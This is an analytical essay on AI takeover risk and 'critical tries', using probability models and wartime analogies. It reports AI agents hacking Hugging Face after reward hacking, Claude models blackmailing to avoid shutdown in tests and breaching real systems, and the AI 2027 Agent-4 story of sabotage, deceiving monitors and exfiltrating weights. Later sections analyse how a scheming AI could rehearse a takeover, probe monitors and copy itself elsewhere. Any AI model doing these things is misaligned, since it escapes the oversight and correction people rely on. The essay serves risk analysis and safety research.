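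Nobody died, but the response was faster and larger than the reader's rule about casualties would lead one to expect. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its training, and *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) described stronger safeguards for its most advanced models. A research model still gained limited internet access in September. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reported that frontier training had resumed with no live internet access, and that a central system could now halt a job's output within 35 seconds.

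Hugging Face didn't sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked instead for full records of what the models had done and for $100 million in computing power, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). The state of California sued on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported.

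The law has changed less. California and New York already had statutes requiring large AI companies to disclose critical safety incidents, but Booth found that they apply only to incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI therefore had no legal duty to reveal the break-in. By early December, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, according to the publication Transformer, but none had become law.

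People also disagreed about how to respond to the incident. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes how dozens of companies led by Nvidia formed an alliance within days to build open-source AI tools for cyberdefence. Many of them had just signed a letter urging the US government not to ban models with public weights. Some safety advocates drew nearly the opposite lesson, because users can sometimes remove the safeguards from such models, and observers estimated that they were only three to six months behind the models that had carried out the attack. Both sides appear to have been responding sincerely to the same warning.

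They also disagreed about what had gone wrong. OpenAI at first saw the incident mainly as a security issue, which is close to what the reader had feared, but later said publicly that misalignment was behind it. Constantin reports that, by OpenAI's account, training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. A training process that rewards undetected cheating could reproduce the problem in the next model, so retraining might not make a failure final. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that OpenAI still treats the problem as mostly prosaic. Researchers quoted by Sabin (2026) in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* likewise think that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents.

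This evidence fits Byrnes's doubt better than the hope that one failed attempt would end the AI's chances. People took the warning seriously and made some sacrifices, but the September incident followed within about two months and development continued. However, five months is a short time to judge whether the reaction will last. The optimists could also still be right about an actual takeover attempt, because a model caught trying to seize power would be far more frightening than one caught cheating on a test.

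### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose misaligned AIs make n attempts at takeover, and each succeeds with probability p regardless of how the others went. The chance that they all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so:

P(at least one attempt succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an AI makes ten independent attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. So at least one would probably succeed even though each attempt would probably fail, as the strong form of the symmetry reply holds. With more attempts, this is true even at much worse odds for the AI: the total chance is about 63% for a hundred attempts at 1% each, or for a thousand at 0.1%. To hold the total risk from ten attempts to 10%, people would have to keep the chance for each at about 1%.

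These numbers are calculated as if nobody learns anything from a failure. If defenders learn enough to halve p after each failure, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total chance of a takeover never exceeds about 19%, however many attempts follow. But p could also rise, because later AIs will probably be more capable and may have read about the earlier failures. The table starts every case at 10%.

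| Chance of success after each failure | Total after 2 attempts | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves | 15% | 18% | 19% |
| Falls more slowly (10%, then 10%/2, 10%/3, ...) | 15% | 21% | 26% |
| Stays at 10% | 19% | 41% | 65% |
| Rises by a quarter | 21% | 60% | 99% |

In the second row, defenders improve after every failure, but the total chance of a takeover still reaches 53% after a thousand attempts and keeps rising towards 100%. In an endless series, the total stays below 100% only if the chances of the separate attempts add up to a finite number, as they do when each is half the last. Either defenders have to keep improving quickly, or somebody has to end the series by working out how to build AIs that don't attempt takeovers.

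The bottom row shows why a record of repelled attempts can mislead. One commenter made this point with an example from the First World War but named the wrong countries. The closest real case is Serbia, which drove out three Austro-Hungarian invasions in 1914 but fell in late 1915, when Germany and Bulgaria joined the attack. A Serbian general who estimated the danger from the first three invasions would have badly underestimated the fourth.

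The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent, and they may well not be. Suppose there is an even chance that humanity's defences are sound, in which case no attempt can succeed, or weak, in which case each attempt has a 20% chance. The first attempt still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 45% instead of 65%, because there is a 50% chance that all ten are bound to fail. In the extreme case, where either every attempt would work or none would, the total stays at 10% no matter how many there are.

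When outcomes are correlated like this, a failed attempt is good news even if nobody learns how to do better, because it is evidence that the defences are sound. After five failures in the example, the sixth attempt has about a 5% chance of success, half of what it was at the start. This is reassuring only if the sixth AI is much like the first five.

Attempts can also be connected in a more dangerous way. If many AIs act at once, each may be more likely to succeed because people are busy with the others, as in Carlsmith's short-term correlation case. The calculation then has to be redone with a chance higher than 10% for each attempt.

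### Several critical tries for humanity

Kokotajlo applies the same reasoning to the several critical tries that developers may face. If there are two, and the guess of a two-in-three chance of success holds for each, the chance of getting through both is:

2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, or about 44%

With three tries, the developers' chance of succeeding every time falls to 30%. Even with only two tries, they will probably fail at least once, although they are more likely than not to succeed on each try.

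Kokotajlo explicitly assumes that the two tries are independent, but there are good reasons to expect some correlation. The same company might use the same method twice, and if the method works for a fundamental reason, it will probably work again. A well-aligned generation should also be a real help in aligning its successor. If success at the first try guaranteed success at the second, the chance of succeeding at both would be two thirds. For an intermediate case, suppose there is an even chance that developers understand alignment well enough to succeed every time, and that otherwise they have a one-in-three chance at each try. The average chance of success is still two thirds per try, but the chance of succeeding at both is 56%.

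Correlation of this kind raises humanity's chances in both calculations. People have to survive every takeover attempt and succeed at every critical try, so for given odds in each round, they do better if the rounds tend to have the same outcome than if the rounds are independent.

The true odds aren't necessarily better than 44%, because they may get worse from one round to the next. If developers had a two-in-three chance of success on the first try and a one-in-two chance on the second, and the tries were independent, they would have a 33% chance of passing both. Correlation between the tries could raise that to at most 50%, because the chance of passing both can't exceed the chance of passing the harder one.

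## What follows when both sides have only one try

Each side in a war has an opponent whose mistakes could make up for its own, unlike the engineers who build a space probe. The commenter who compared takeover to war, apparently Byrnes, doesn't think a war is especially hard to win, since a side only has to "botch it less than the other guy".

As a toy example, suppose a plan has 20 steps, and an inexperienced team has a 5% chance of a serious error at each. If any error ruins the plan, the team succeeds 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). In less familiar conditions, where the chance of error is 20% per step, it succeeds about 1% of the time. Suppose instead that two such teams compete, the one with fewer errors wins, and a coin toss settles ties. Each team then wins half the time, whether both have a 5% or a 20% chance of error per step.

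If two teams each take 20 steps, one with a 10% chance of error per step and the other with a 20% chance, the better team wins about 81% of the time, even though it has only a 12% chance of making no errors. Likewise, an AI's takeover plan could be almost certain to go wrong somewhere and still be likely to succeed.

### The Maginot Line from both sides

The fortified border in Yudkowsky's essay is the Maginot Line, which France began building in 1929. It cost over €7 billion in today's prices, according to Cardiff University's *The Maginot Line*. Yudkowsky says the forts had underground railways and air conditioning, and would easily have held in the First World War. French planners left a gap at the Ardennes, a hilly forest that they expected to delay a German army for at least three days and probably a week. In May 1940 the Germans came through faster than that, and France fell before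 it could use what it had learned.

Some commenters objected that this misunderstands the line's purpose. The line guarded the border with Germany. The National Interest's *Your History Book Is Wrong* explains that it let second-rate troops hold the forts while France's best armies went north to meet the Germans in Belgium. Robert Kirchubel, a military historian quoted in HowStuffWorks' *Why the Massive Maginot Line Failed to Stop Hitler*, says that the line "did what it was supposed to do", but the rest of the plan failed.

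In *Trying Not to Lose It*, Shuster (2023) blames the Allied commander, General Maurice Gamelin, for preparing only for a main German attack across the plains of central Belgium. The first version of Gamelin's plan kept much of the French Seventh Army in reserve near Reims, but by March 1940 he had committed that army to the far north to link up with the Dutch. General Georges, a subordinate, complained that this stripped away the reserves and that the main attack might come through the centre, but Gamelin overruled him.

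Germany's original plan was almost exactly what Gamelin expected. Hitler rejected it as too predictable and adopted General Erich von Manstein's idea of sending the main force through the Ardennes against the weak French centre. This plan was untried too, although the Germans had rehearsed parts of it, such as the glider assault on the Belgian fort of Eben-Emael. It worked, and the campaign was over in six weeks. The two sides were about equal on the ground, with 135 German divisions against 151 Allied ones, though Germany had the larger air force.

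The historians' correction doesn't affect Yudkowsky's main point, since the French plan as a whole still got only one real test. But it changes the explanation for the failure. France solved the engineering problem of building the forts. The plan failed because Gamelin guessed wrong about what Germany would do, and Germany had changed its plan only months before, so better forts on the German border wouldn't have helped.

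The plan's novelty was partly an advantage for the Germans, because the French had no plan for dealing with it. The same could be true of an AI takeover. If the AI tries something new, it has no record of whether it works, but people also have no practice at stopping it.

A failed try would have been less final for Germany than it was for France. One commenter pointed out that if the Ardennes had stopped the German advance, the Germans would still have been there and could have tried something else. France had no such option once it had lost. An AI that survives its own failed attempt would be in Germany's position.

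None of this shows that attackers usually win. Germany also had an untried plan for defeating France quickly in 1914, and that one failed.

### Does a single round make the sides equal?

Another commenter's claim that a single round pushes the odds towards 50% is true in comparison with a longer contest. Suppose one side wins 60% of single rounds, and the rounds are independent. It can win a best-of-five contest in three rounds, four or five, so its chance is:

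0.6³ + 3 × 0.6³ × 0.4 + 6 × 0.6³ × 0.4² ≈ 21.6% + 25.9% + 20.7% ≈ 68%

If the weaker side wins 40% of single rounds, it wins only 32% of best-of-five contests, because luck evens out more over a longer contest. The stronger side still has a 60% chance of winning a single round, and a larger advantage could raise that to 90%.

Economists often model a contest with a formula of this kind:

p = a / (a + b)

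Here p is the first side's chance of winning, and a and b are the two sides' effective strengths, which include skill and preparation as well as resources. In the table, the AI is the first side.

| AI's strength compared with people's | AI wins a single round | AI wins a best-of-five |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 20% | 6% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% |
| One and a half times | 60% | 68% |
| Four times | 80% | 94% |
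| Nine times | 90% | 99% |

Suppose the AI has a strength of 6 and people have 4, giving the AI a 60% chance of winning. If inexperience halves both strengths, to 3 and 2, the AI's chance is still 60%. If the AI instead loses two thirds of its strength and people lose only half, both are left with 2 and the odds are even. Inexperience therefore shifts the odds against whichever side loses the larger share of its strength, and we can't tell which side that is just from knowing that both have only one try.

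Unfamiliar conditions might also make the result depend more on luck. One way to represent this is to replace each side's strength with its square root. An AI nine times as strong as its opponents then has a 75% chance of winning instead of 90%, and one 99 times as strong has a 91% chance instead of 99%. This moves the odds towards 50%, but an AI with a large enough advantage is still likely to win.

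The formula's estimate is only as accurate as the strengths put into it. Germany won the 1940 campaign in France because it had far more force than the French at the place where it attacked. Counting total divisions misses this and would give Germany a 47% chance of winning (135/286). Similarly, people have vastly more money, factories and soldiers than any AI, but those help little if people can't use them in time.

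### Agent-4's first try

The commenter who made the claim about single rounds gave the example of Agent-4, the misaligned model in *AI 2027*. People catch it on what the commenter calls its first critical try at existing while misaligned. The commenter thought people would have been less likely to catch it if it could have gone back and tried again.

In the scenario, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 do research for a fictional company called OpenBrain at about 50 times human thinking speed. Agent-4 plans to keep looking loyal rather than try to escape. When OpenBrain lets it design the next model, Agent-5, it plans to secretly align that model to itself.

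An older model, Agent-3, notices that Agent-4 gets better at some alignment tasks when random noise is added to it, as if it had been devoting some of its ability to sabotaging the work. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also show many copies thinking about deception and AI takeover, sometimes when their work gives them no reason to.

This evidence is only circumstantial, and a Chinese competitor is two months behind. In one ending, OpenBrain carries on, and Agent-4 gives Agent-5 the goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. *AI 2027 Response* quotes this passage. In the other ending, a committee of company leaders and officials votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts off the copies' shared memory, so they have to write to one another in English. Researchers then question isolated copies, which can't agree on a story, and their lies contradict one another enough to get Agent-4 shut down.

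Both sides make mistakes in this story. OpenBrain puts Agent-4 in charge of its cybersecurity, and Agent-4 leaves traces of its sabotage and relies on a shared memory that people can take away. Its lies work only while its copies can coordinate, so it too fails under a distribution shift. In the first ending, however, Agent-4 wins even after it is caught.

In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, a 2026 variant of the scenario, Agent-4 makes a more cautious plan because it realises that people may well detect it. When suspicion grows, it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of its weights and allies with the leading Chinese model. The US president orders OpenBrain to shut down every copy, but the stolen copy hides its weights in several places around the world.

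This Agent-4 in effect follows Yudkowsky's advice. It assumes that something will go wrong and plans so that one failure won't be fatal. A commenter on his essay similarly predicted that a superintelligence would behave like "a careful engineer rather than a graceless elephant". An AI that understands the argument from oneshotness has a reason, as developers do, to make its own try less critical.

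### Alignment and takeover are not opposite outcomes

In a war, stalemates aside, one side's failure is the other's success. So "first tries usually fail" can't be true of both attack and defence in the same set of wars. Alignment and takeover don't have this relationship. For any given AI, there are four possible combinations:

| | No takeover | Takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment succeeds | The AI does what its developers intend, and people keep control | The AI seizes power because its developers want it to |
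| Alignment fails | The AI has the wrong aims or behaves badly, but people keep control | The AI seizes power for aims of its own, or destroys humanity while trying |

The world is currently in the bottom-left box. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published case studies of harmful or misaligned behaviour it found by running AI models in simulated workplaces and similar settings. Even so, people are still in control.

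*AI 2027* has a more dramatic example of alignment failing on a try that wasn't critical. After shutting down Agent-4, OpenBrain builds a less capable model called Safer-1, which is also misaligned. But Safer-1 has to reason in plain English, so people would notice any substantial plotting. OpenBrain studies how Safer-1's aims went wrong and uses what it learns to build an aligned successor.

The top-right box is easy to overlook. In the same ending, some of the people in charge fantasise about making the AIs secretly loyal to themselves and using them to take over the world. This counts as takeover only if control by a handful of people doesn't count as humanity's control. Either way, better methods for making AIs obedient wouldn't prevent it, and might make it easier.

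The bottom-right box includes cases where the AI loses as well. One commenter described an AI that kills everyone with an engineered virus and then can't keep itself running. In that case, humanity permanently loses control, but the AI still fails to achieve its goals.

With made-up numbers, suppose alignment has a 60% chance of failing, and a misaligned AI then has a 30% chance of taking over. Leaving aside takeovers that developers want:

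- P(alignment succeeds) = 40%
- P(alignment fails, but there is no takeover) = 60% × 70% = 42%
- P(alignment fails and the AI takes over) = 60% × 30% = 18%

Humanity and the AI are each more likely to fail than succeed on their one try, and the most likely outcome is that both fail. But an 18% chance of takeover is still an enormous risk, so humanity isn't safe even if first tries tend to fail for both sides.

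### What an AI with a decisive strategic advantage already has

By definition, an AI with a decisive strategic advantage would succeed if it tried, despite its inexperience and any mistakes it would make. An AI that controls plenty of hardware but would ruin its attempt by misjudging how people react doesn't have that advantage.

One of Yudkowsky's defenders in the comments compared AI takeover to a person taking over an anthill. Ants could in theory bite someone to death, but a person would think of this beforehand and bring insecticide. The reader replied that an anthill is a simple system and human society isn't. Both could be right, because the defender is describing an AI that has the advantage, while the reader doubts that the first AI to attempt a takeover will have it.

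So the symmetry reply can bear only on whether and when an AI gets the advantage, and on whether the AI knows it has it. Inexperience means that an AI needs more strength to get the advantage. Nothing is quite certain in practice, so suppose that a 95% chance of success counts as having the advantage. By the contest formula, an AI then needs 19 times people's strength. If inexperience halves the AI's strength and leaves people's unchanged, the AI needs 38 times people's strength to begin with. If its relative strength doubles every six months, this delays the advantage by six months. A handicap that cut its strength to an eighth would delay the advantage by a year and a half. These delays could be very valuable, but they would end if AIs kept improving faster than people's defences.

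The AI might also misjudge its relative strength. Suppose it is 99 times as strong as its opponents but thinks it equally likely that the two sides are evenly matched. It would put its chance of success at about 75% (halfway between 99% and 50%) instead of 99%, and might hold back from an attempt that would have worked. An overconfident AI would instead attempt a takeover without having the advantage.

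This argument risks being circular. The reader worried that if an early AI tried to take over and failed, Yudkowsky would say it hadn't been a real superintelligence, and that people might agree an AI was one only after it had taken over. The same complaint applies to decisive strategic advantage if success is the only sign of it. Forecasts that use the idea need independent evidence, such as what the AI can do, which systems it can reach and how quickly people could cut it off.

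### How far each form of the reply gets

The weak form is correct about contests, but whether it is comforting depends on how likely someone already thought a takeover was to succeed. The square-root adjustment would lower a 95% estimate to about 81% but raise a 5% estimate to about 19%. People who find the reply comforting usually have the first case in mind. The same adjustment should make them more worried about an AI that seems too weak to win.

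The strong form applies to whatever part of a takeover is engineering. Suppose an AI's plan depends on new machinery that has an even chance of working, and that the AI would then have a 60% chance of winning the contest:

P(the attempt succeeds) = 50% × 60% = 30%

If the plan needs three such inventions and they work or fail independently, the chance falls to 7.5%. This is an advantage for people, because they usually keep control if nothing works. The Allies hoped for something similar in 1940, when they planned to hold the Germans to a stalemate for about two years while building up their own forces.

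However, the AI gets to choose its plan. Yudkowsky says that good engineers succeed partly because they know which projects are beyond them, and a capable AI could show the same judgement. It might avoid new inventions and rely on hacking, persuasion and existing machines. People's defences can also depend on untested engineering, such as an emergency shutdown that nobody has ever carried out, in which case the AI's plan may not need to work very well.

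The strong form is therefore a good argument against takeover plans that need several untested things to work the first time, like the one with self-replicating bacteria. It is much weaker against a plan made of familiar parts, especially if the AI can test those parts separately before combining them.

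## Which side can practise beforehand

Developers practise alignment all the time. They train a model, test it, change the training if they find a problem, and try again. Almost none of these tries is critical. For example, when Claude 4 models blackmailed fictional engineers in a test, nobody was hurt, and Anthropic changed how it trained later models.

An AI that wants to take over can't openly practise a takeover, but it uses many of the skills it would need, often because people ask it to.

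### Ten dollars and a billion

In a later essay than his one on critical tries, Carlsmith calls the developers' difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". They need an AI that turns down a real chance to seize power, but they have to develop it using only situations where it has no such chance.

Yudkowsky illustrates this difficulty with the example of lending someone ten dollars to test whether they can be trusted with a billion. He points out that the test fails even if the borrower stays the same person and gets no cleverer, because the borrower can work out when stealing is worthwhile.

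How much a lender learns from small loans depends on how patient a dishonest borrower would be. Suppose the lender starts out thinking that the borrower is equally likely to be honest or a thief, and that a thief would keep any given small loan with probability s. After n repaid loans:

P(honest) = 1 / (1 + (1 − s)ⁿ)

If a thief would keep one small loan in ten, 20 repaid loans raise the chance that the borrower is honest from 50% to 89%. If a thief would keep only one in a hundred, the same 20 repayments raise it to 55%. A thief who always waits for the billion would repay every small loan, so the lender would learn nothing from the repayments, however many there were.

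Developers can run thousands of tests, which would expose even an AI that misbehaves one time in a hundred if its behaviour in each test were independent. But an AI that has decided to wait would behave well in all of them because of that decision. The argument is therefore strongest when the schemer is patient and capable, and fairly weak when it is clumsy.

Yudkowsky also imagines the philosophers of a Greek city choosing a future dictator by watching how a boy behaves. This is partly the same problem, because the boy knows they are watching and that bigger people will hit him if he misbehaves. But he might also be entirely sincere as a child and still grow up to be a bad ruler. The philosophers couldn't discover this by catching him in a lie, so they would need to know how boys like him change.

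Carlsmith thinks people can sometimes make this kind of leap. He is quite confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him given the chance, although the friend has never had one. He adds that an AI has to behave well only in the dangerous situations it actually meets, not in every imaginable one.

The friend is a somewhat easier case than an AI, though. Many people have had an opportunity to kill a friend and very few have done it, so Carlsmith's confidence rests partly on how other humans have behaved in the same position. Nobody has a record like that for AIs that could take over.

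### How much practice is enough

In 2022 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano complained that Yudkowsky often conflated the claim that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, which Christiano accepted, with the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Sam Marks, now at Anthropic, commented that talking about critical tries understated the importance of trial and error on non-critical ones.

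Yudkowsky says he isn't making the second claim, only that people won't learn enough. One of his defenders compared the critics to someone who is asked whether this month's paintings will cover the rent and replies that selling paintings is an important source of income.

People disagree about how much testing would be enough because they disagree about how likely a difference between the tests and the critical moment is to be fatal. One commenter thought that, on Yudkowsky's view, a single relevant difference would probably be fatal, while more hopeful researchers think most differences are harmless. If there are five differences and each independently has a 50% chance of being fatal, people have about a 3% chance of surviving. If each has a 5% chance, they have about a 77% chance.

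Another commenter argued that weaker AIs help whether a given kind of misalignment appears early or late. People can study it if it appears early. If it appears late, the earlier AIs don't have it and can first do a great deal of useful work, perhaps including most of the remaining alignment research. This seems right but incomplete. In the first case, the remedy still has to work on a stronger model, and the commenter accepted that it might not. In the second, people have to know that the earlier AIs don't have the problem and aren't just hiding it.

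The commenter who compared takeover to war gave an example of practice that doesn't help. If someone fears that a nuclear weapon of a certain yield might set the atmosphere on fire, exploding one with a tenth of that yield, then one with a fifth, shows only that the threshold, if there is one, is higher. The commenter sometimes sees people take comfort from gradual AI progress without explaining how the earlier steps make the later ones safer.

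Physicists in the Manhattan Project did worry about this. They calculated whether burning air would lose energy faster than it produced it, which let them draw some conclusions about explosions nobody had yet set off. Small experiments are much more useful to people who have a theory connecting them to the large case. A commenter who works from the mathematical side of alignment similarly argued that people have little chance of generalising correctly from AI experiments without mathematical theory to interpret them. Developers have some theory of this kind, but nothing as dependable as the physicists' energy calculation.

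Marks restated the disagreement in a 2026 comment on Yudkowsky's essay. Marks says that each level of AI capability carries some probability of a catastrophe that people can't recover from, so there will be critical tries. But that probability depends on what people do beforehand with less capable AIs: research on alignment and control, strengthening the world's defences, and getting as much useful work as possible out of the weaker systems. Marks expects that this preparation can substantially change the overall risk, and that forecasts that leave it out will be noticeably worse. How much it helps depends on how long people have with the weaker AIs, how well they use the time, and how similar those AIs are to the stronger ones.

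On this account, the two sides disagree about how much preparation helps, and Marks says the 2026 essay does nothing to settle that. This seems fair, since his examples show only that practice can fall short.

### How well alignment training carries over

Some of this can be measured, and one of the best attempts is *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which Marks co-authored. The paper investigates why Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional tests to avoid being shut down, and mostly blames a gap in the training. Nearly all of Anthropic's safety training had consisted of ordinary chats without tools. This was enough while people mainly used the models for chatting, but not once a model could read and send emails by itself.

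Safety training that used to work failed after a fairly mundane change of conditions, as Yudkowsky would expect. The failure also fits what Marks would expect, because it happened in a test and developers could fix it.

The researchers then compared ways of fixing it. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three tests, which gave it the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They first trained it on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the tests and in which the AI always declined to misbehave, but the rate fell only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its ethical obligations, the rate fell to about 3%, and nearly three times as much of this material cut it to about 1%.

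Next they tried material that was much less like the tests. In it, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and the AI gives a thoughtful answer without having to act. This produced the same improvement with 3 million tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one) instead of about 85 million. The resulting model also did better than the others on a broader automated audit.

By contrast, training on cases like the tests improved the test scores without reducing misbehaviour in separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider this risky, because most of the problem remains but no longer shows up in the developers' measurements. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, and it hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test. In situations far from its training, however, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model to get the newer training. The two models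 also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to the training.

The explanations in the advice seem to have mattered a lot. As the last step in preparing the material, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers skipped that step, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time instead of about 1%.

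In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs. Neither was written to resemble the tests. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The benefit of the constitutional documents also lasted through further training, but that training was meant to make the model harmless. It is less clear whether the benefit would last through long training for something else, such as winning at business.

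Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested a different kind of transfer in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method and trained a target model for about half an hour on a single chip. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations with an automated auditor, and on models up to 4.7 times as large as the target. These methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

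That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to develop a technique on a small model and use it on a larger one. But researchers already knew how to measure these problems, while scheming by a patient AI is hard to benchmark. Anthropic also notes that nobody checked whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks.

The general picture is less encouraging. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team works at the same company as Kutasov's, and the update came seven months later. The two accounts are compatible, since a few methods can carry over well while most don't. But they suggest that developers can't assume a method will carry over and have to check each time.

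In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Anthropic's Evan Hubinger considered most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones. These views are consistent if success with today's models is only weak evidence about later ones.

These experiments test transfer from chat to email, or from one model to a larger one, and the AI is unable to take over in any of these settings. They therefore don't test the change Yudkowsky cares about most, from an AI that can't take over to one that can. They do show that the amount of transfer varies enormously with the method, which supports Marks's view that good preparation can change the odds.

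Developers may also have fewer safe ways to practise as AIs improve. Carlsmith notes that a superintelligence good enough at manipulation might be dangerous to talk to at any length, and one good enough at hacking might be dangerous to run on most computers. Developers also can't observe how an AI behaves in situations that don't exist yet, such as a world where someone has really cured cancer.

### What an AI practises at work

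An AI gets much of its practice from its ordinary work. An agent that repairs software has to find the flaws in it, which is most of what a hacker does. One that manages other agents has to divide up a task and notice when part of it has gone wrong.

This practice is often quite realistic. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that everything was simulated, and none of them was attempting a takeover. But they got past real defences, so the incidents are better evidence than any exercise that AIs can do that part of a takeover.

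AIs also work in large numbers. If 300 copies of a model each carry out the same step and none fails, the failure rate is below 1% with about 95% confidence, assuming the trials are independent and conditions stay the same. No human conspirator gets to try a step 300 times beforehand. But the copies can benefit only if the results reach the copy making the plan, through shared notes or later training. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had a message board for sharing results. Developers control most such channels, at least in principle.

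A first attempt is partly a retry if its components have been used before, though it can still fail. The aerospace engineer who described early cubesats in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay said that about half of them failed, and that the failure rate later fell to about 20%. One reason was that universities could buy components that had already flown on other people's satellites. The engineer counted those earlier flights as retries in effect.

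An AI can also learn from history, as can people, though it has read about more coups, sieges and frauds than any general has. But humans carried out all of these, and they needed other people's cooperation and couldn't copy themselves. The lessons might mislead an AI about its own case, much as the French army's study of the First World War helped it prepare for the wrong campaign.

The remaining option is simulation. A model trained on human writing can guess fairly well how an official will answer an email, and it can check such guesses against ordinary correspondence. Longer sequences are harder to predict because each response depends on the ones before. If an AI has a 90% chance of predicting each of ten responses correctly, and its errors are independent, it has about a 35% chance of getting all ten right.

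### What it can't practise openly

An AI can't rehearse a whole takeover in the real world, because the rehearsal would be an attempt. It also can't easily find out how people, or the AIs that monitor it, behave once they know they are under attack.

A scheming AI can watch how people respond to lesser incidents. A later model could learn from the events of 2026 that staff let a test continue after an alert, and how soon a company stopped training afterwards. But those people thought they were dealing with a model that cheats, not one trying to take over.

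The AI could also provoke small reactions, for instance by doing something slightly suspicious to see whether a monitor objects. This would give it some practice, but each attempt could expose it. If the risk of exposure is 5% each time, the total risk over ten attempts is about 40%.

People can practise beforehand by holding shutdown drills and having AIs play the attacker. In mid-2026, Anthropic published work of this kind, including SLEIGHT-Bench, a collection of transcripts designed to evade AI monitors, and a method for testing whether training can stop a scheming AI from deliberately doing poor alignment research. The weakness of such exercises is that an AI playing the attacker might not do its best.

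The value of practising the parts of a plan is limited by whatever remains unpractised. As a rough illustration:

P(the plan works) = P(every part works) × P(the parts work together) × P(the response doesn't stop it)

Each probability here assumes that the earlier conditions hold. Suppose a plan has 20 parts that each work 99% of the time, and the other two factors are 50% each. The plan then works about 20% of the time (0.99²⁰ × 0.5 × 0.5). If the AI practises until each part works 99.9% of the time, the total rises only to about 24.5%, and perfect parts would raise it only to 25%.

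### The assault on Eben-Emael

Armies have a lot of experience with operations they can carry out only once. One of the most successful was the German capture of Eben-Emael, a Belgian fort whose guns covered bridges the German army needed. On 10 May 1940, soldiers landed on its roof in gliders and attacked the guns with a new type of explosive charge. William McRaven, a US Navy SEAL who later commanded American special operations forces, wrote a thesis and then a book about such operations. In an extract published by Random House, he asks how 69 Germans could have beaten 650 defenders in the largest fortress of its time.

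Rehearsal is part of the answer. According to The Objective Standard, Rudolf Witzig, the officer in charge of the assault, told McRaven in an interview that he had aerial photographs of the fort and blueprints from a German subcontractor who had helped to build it. His men practised on an airfield marked out to match, where they could walk the distances between the fort's guns as often as they liked before their only attack.

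According to Small Wars Journal, McRaven compared eight operations to work out how a small force defeats a larger one that has dug itself in. His central idea is "relative superiority", the point at which the attackers gain a decisive advantage over a stronger enemy, which they then have to keep. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Building upon McRaven’s Foundation* summarises his method for reaching that point as making a simple plan, concealing it, rehearsing it repeatedly and realistically, and carrying it out with surprise, speed and a clear purpose.

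The plan at Eben-Emael worked despite a serious mishap. Two of the gliders, including Witzig's, failed to reach the fort on time, and the troops in the others disabled most of the important guns without him. The Germans had less control over what the Belgians would do. Other glider troops attacked three nearby bridges that morning and captured two, but the defenders blew up the third before the Germans could take it.

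The comparison with an AI helps show how much an attacker can learn from parts of an operation, but the two cases differ in several ways. Witzig's men trained in their own country, where no Belgian could see them. A scheming AI would have to rehearse on computers that belong to the people it plans to overpower, or else escape first, which is already a large part of the operation. The fort also stayed in place, with walls and guns that matched the blueprints, whereas people can change an AI's permissions or monitors overnight.

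Another of McRaven's cases shows what happens when the target changes. In 1970, American troops rehearsed at length for a raid to rescue prisoners from the Son Tay camp in North Vietnam. They carried out the raid very well, but the prisoners had been gone for months.

Most importantly, Witzig's men only needed to hold their advantage until the German army arrived, and the fort surrendered the next day. An AI has no army coming to relieve it unless it has already obtained one, and a takeover has to last. Relative superiority over one company's security team for an afternoon would fall far short of a decisive strategic advantage, though the AI might use that time to copy itself somewhere safer.

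### Which practice is worth most

An AI's practice is most likely to carry over when the everyday task is nearly identical to the hostile one. For example, breaking into a computer is much the same whether the aim is to pass a test or to seize power. Practice at persuading people probably carries over less well, because people who trust an assistant may stop trusting it as soon as something goes wrong. Simulating the response to an open attack is probably the least useful practice, because the AI has almost nothing to check the simulation against.

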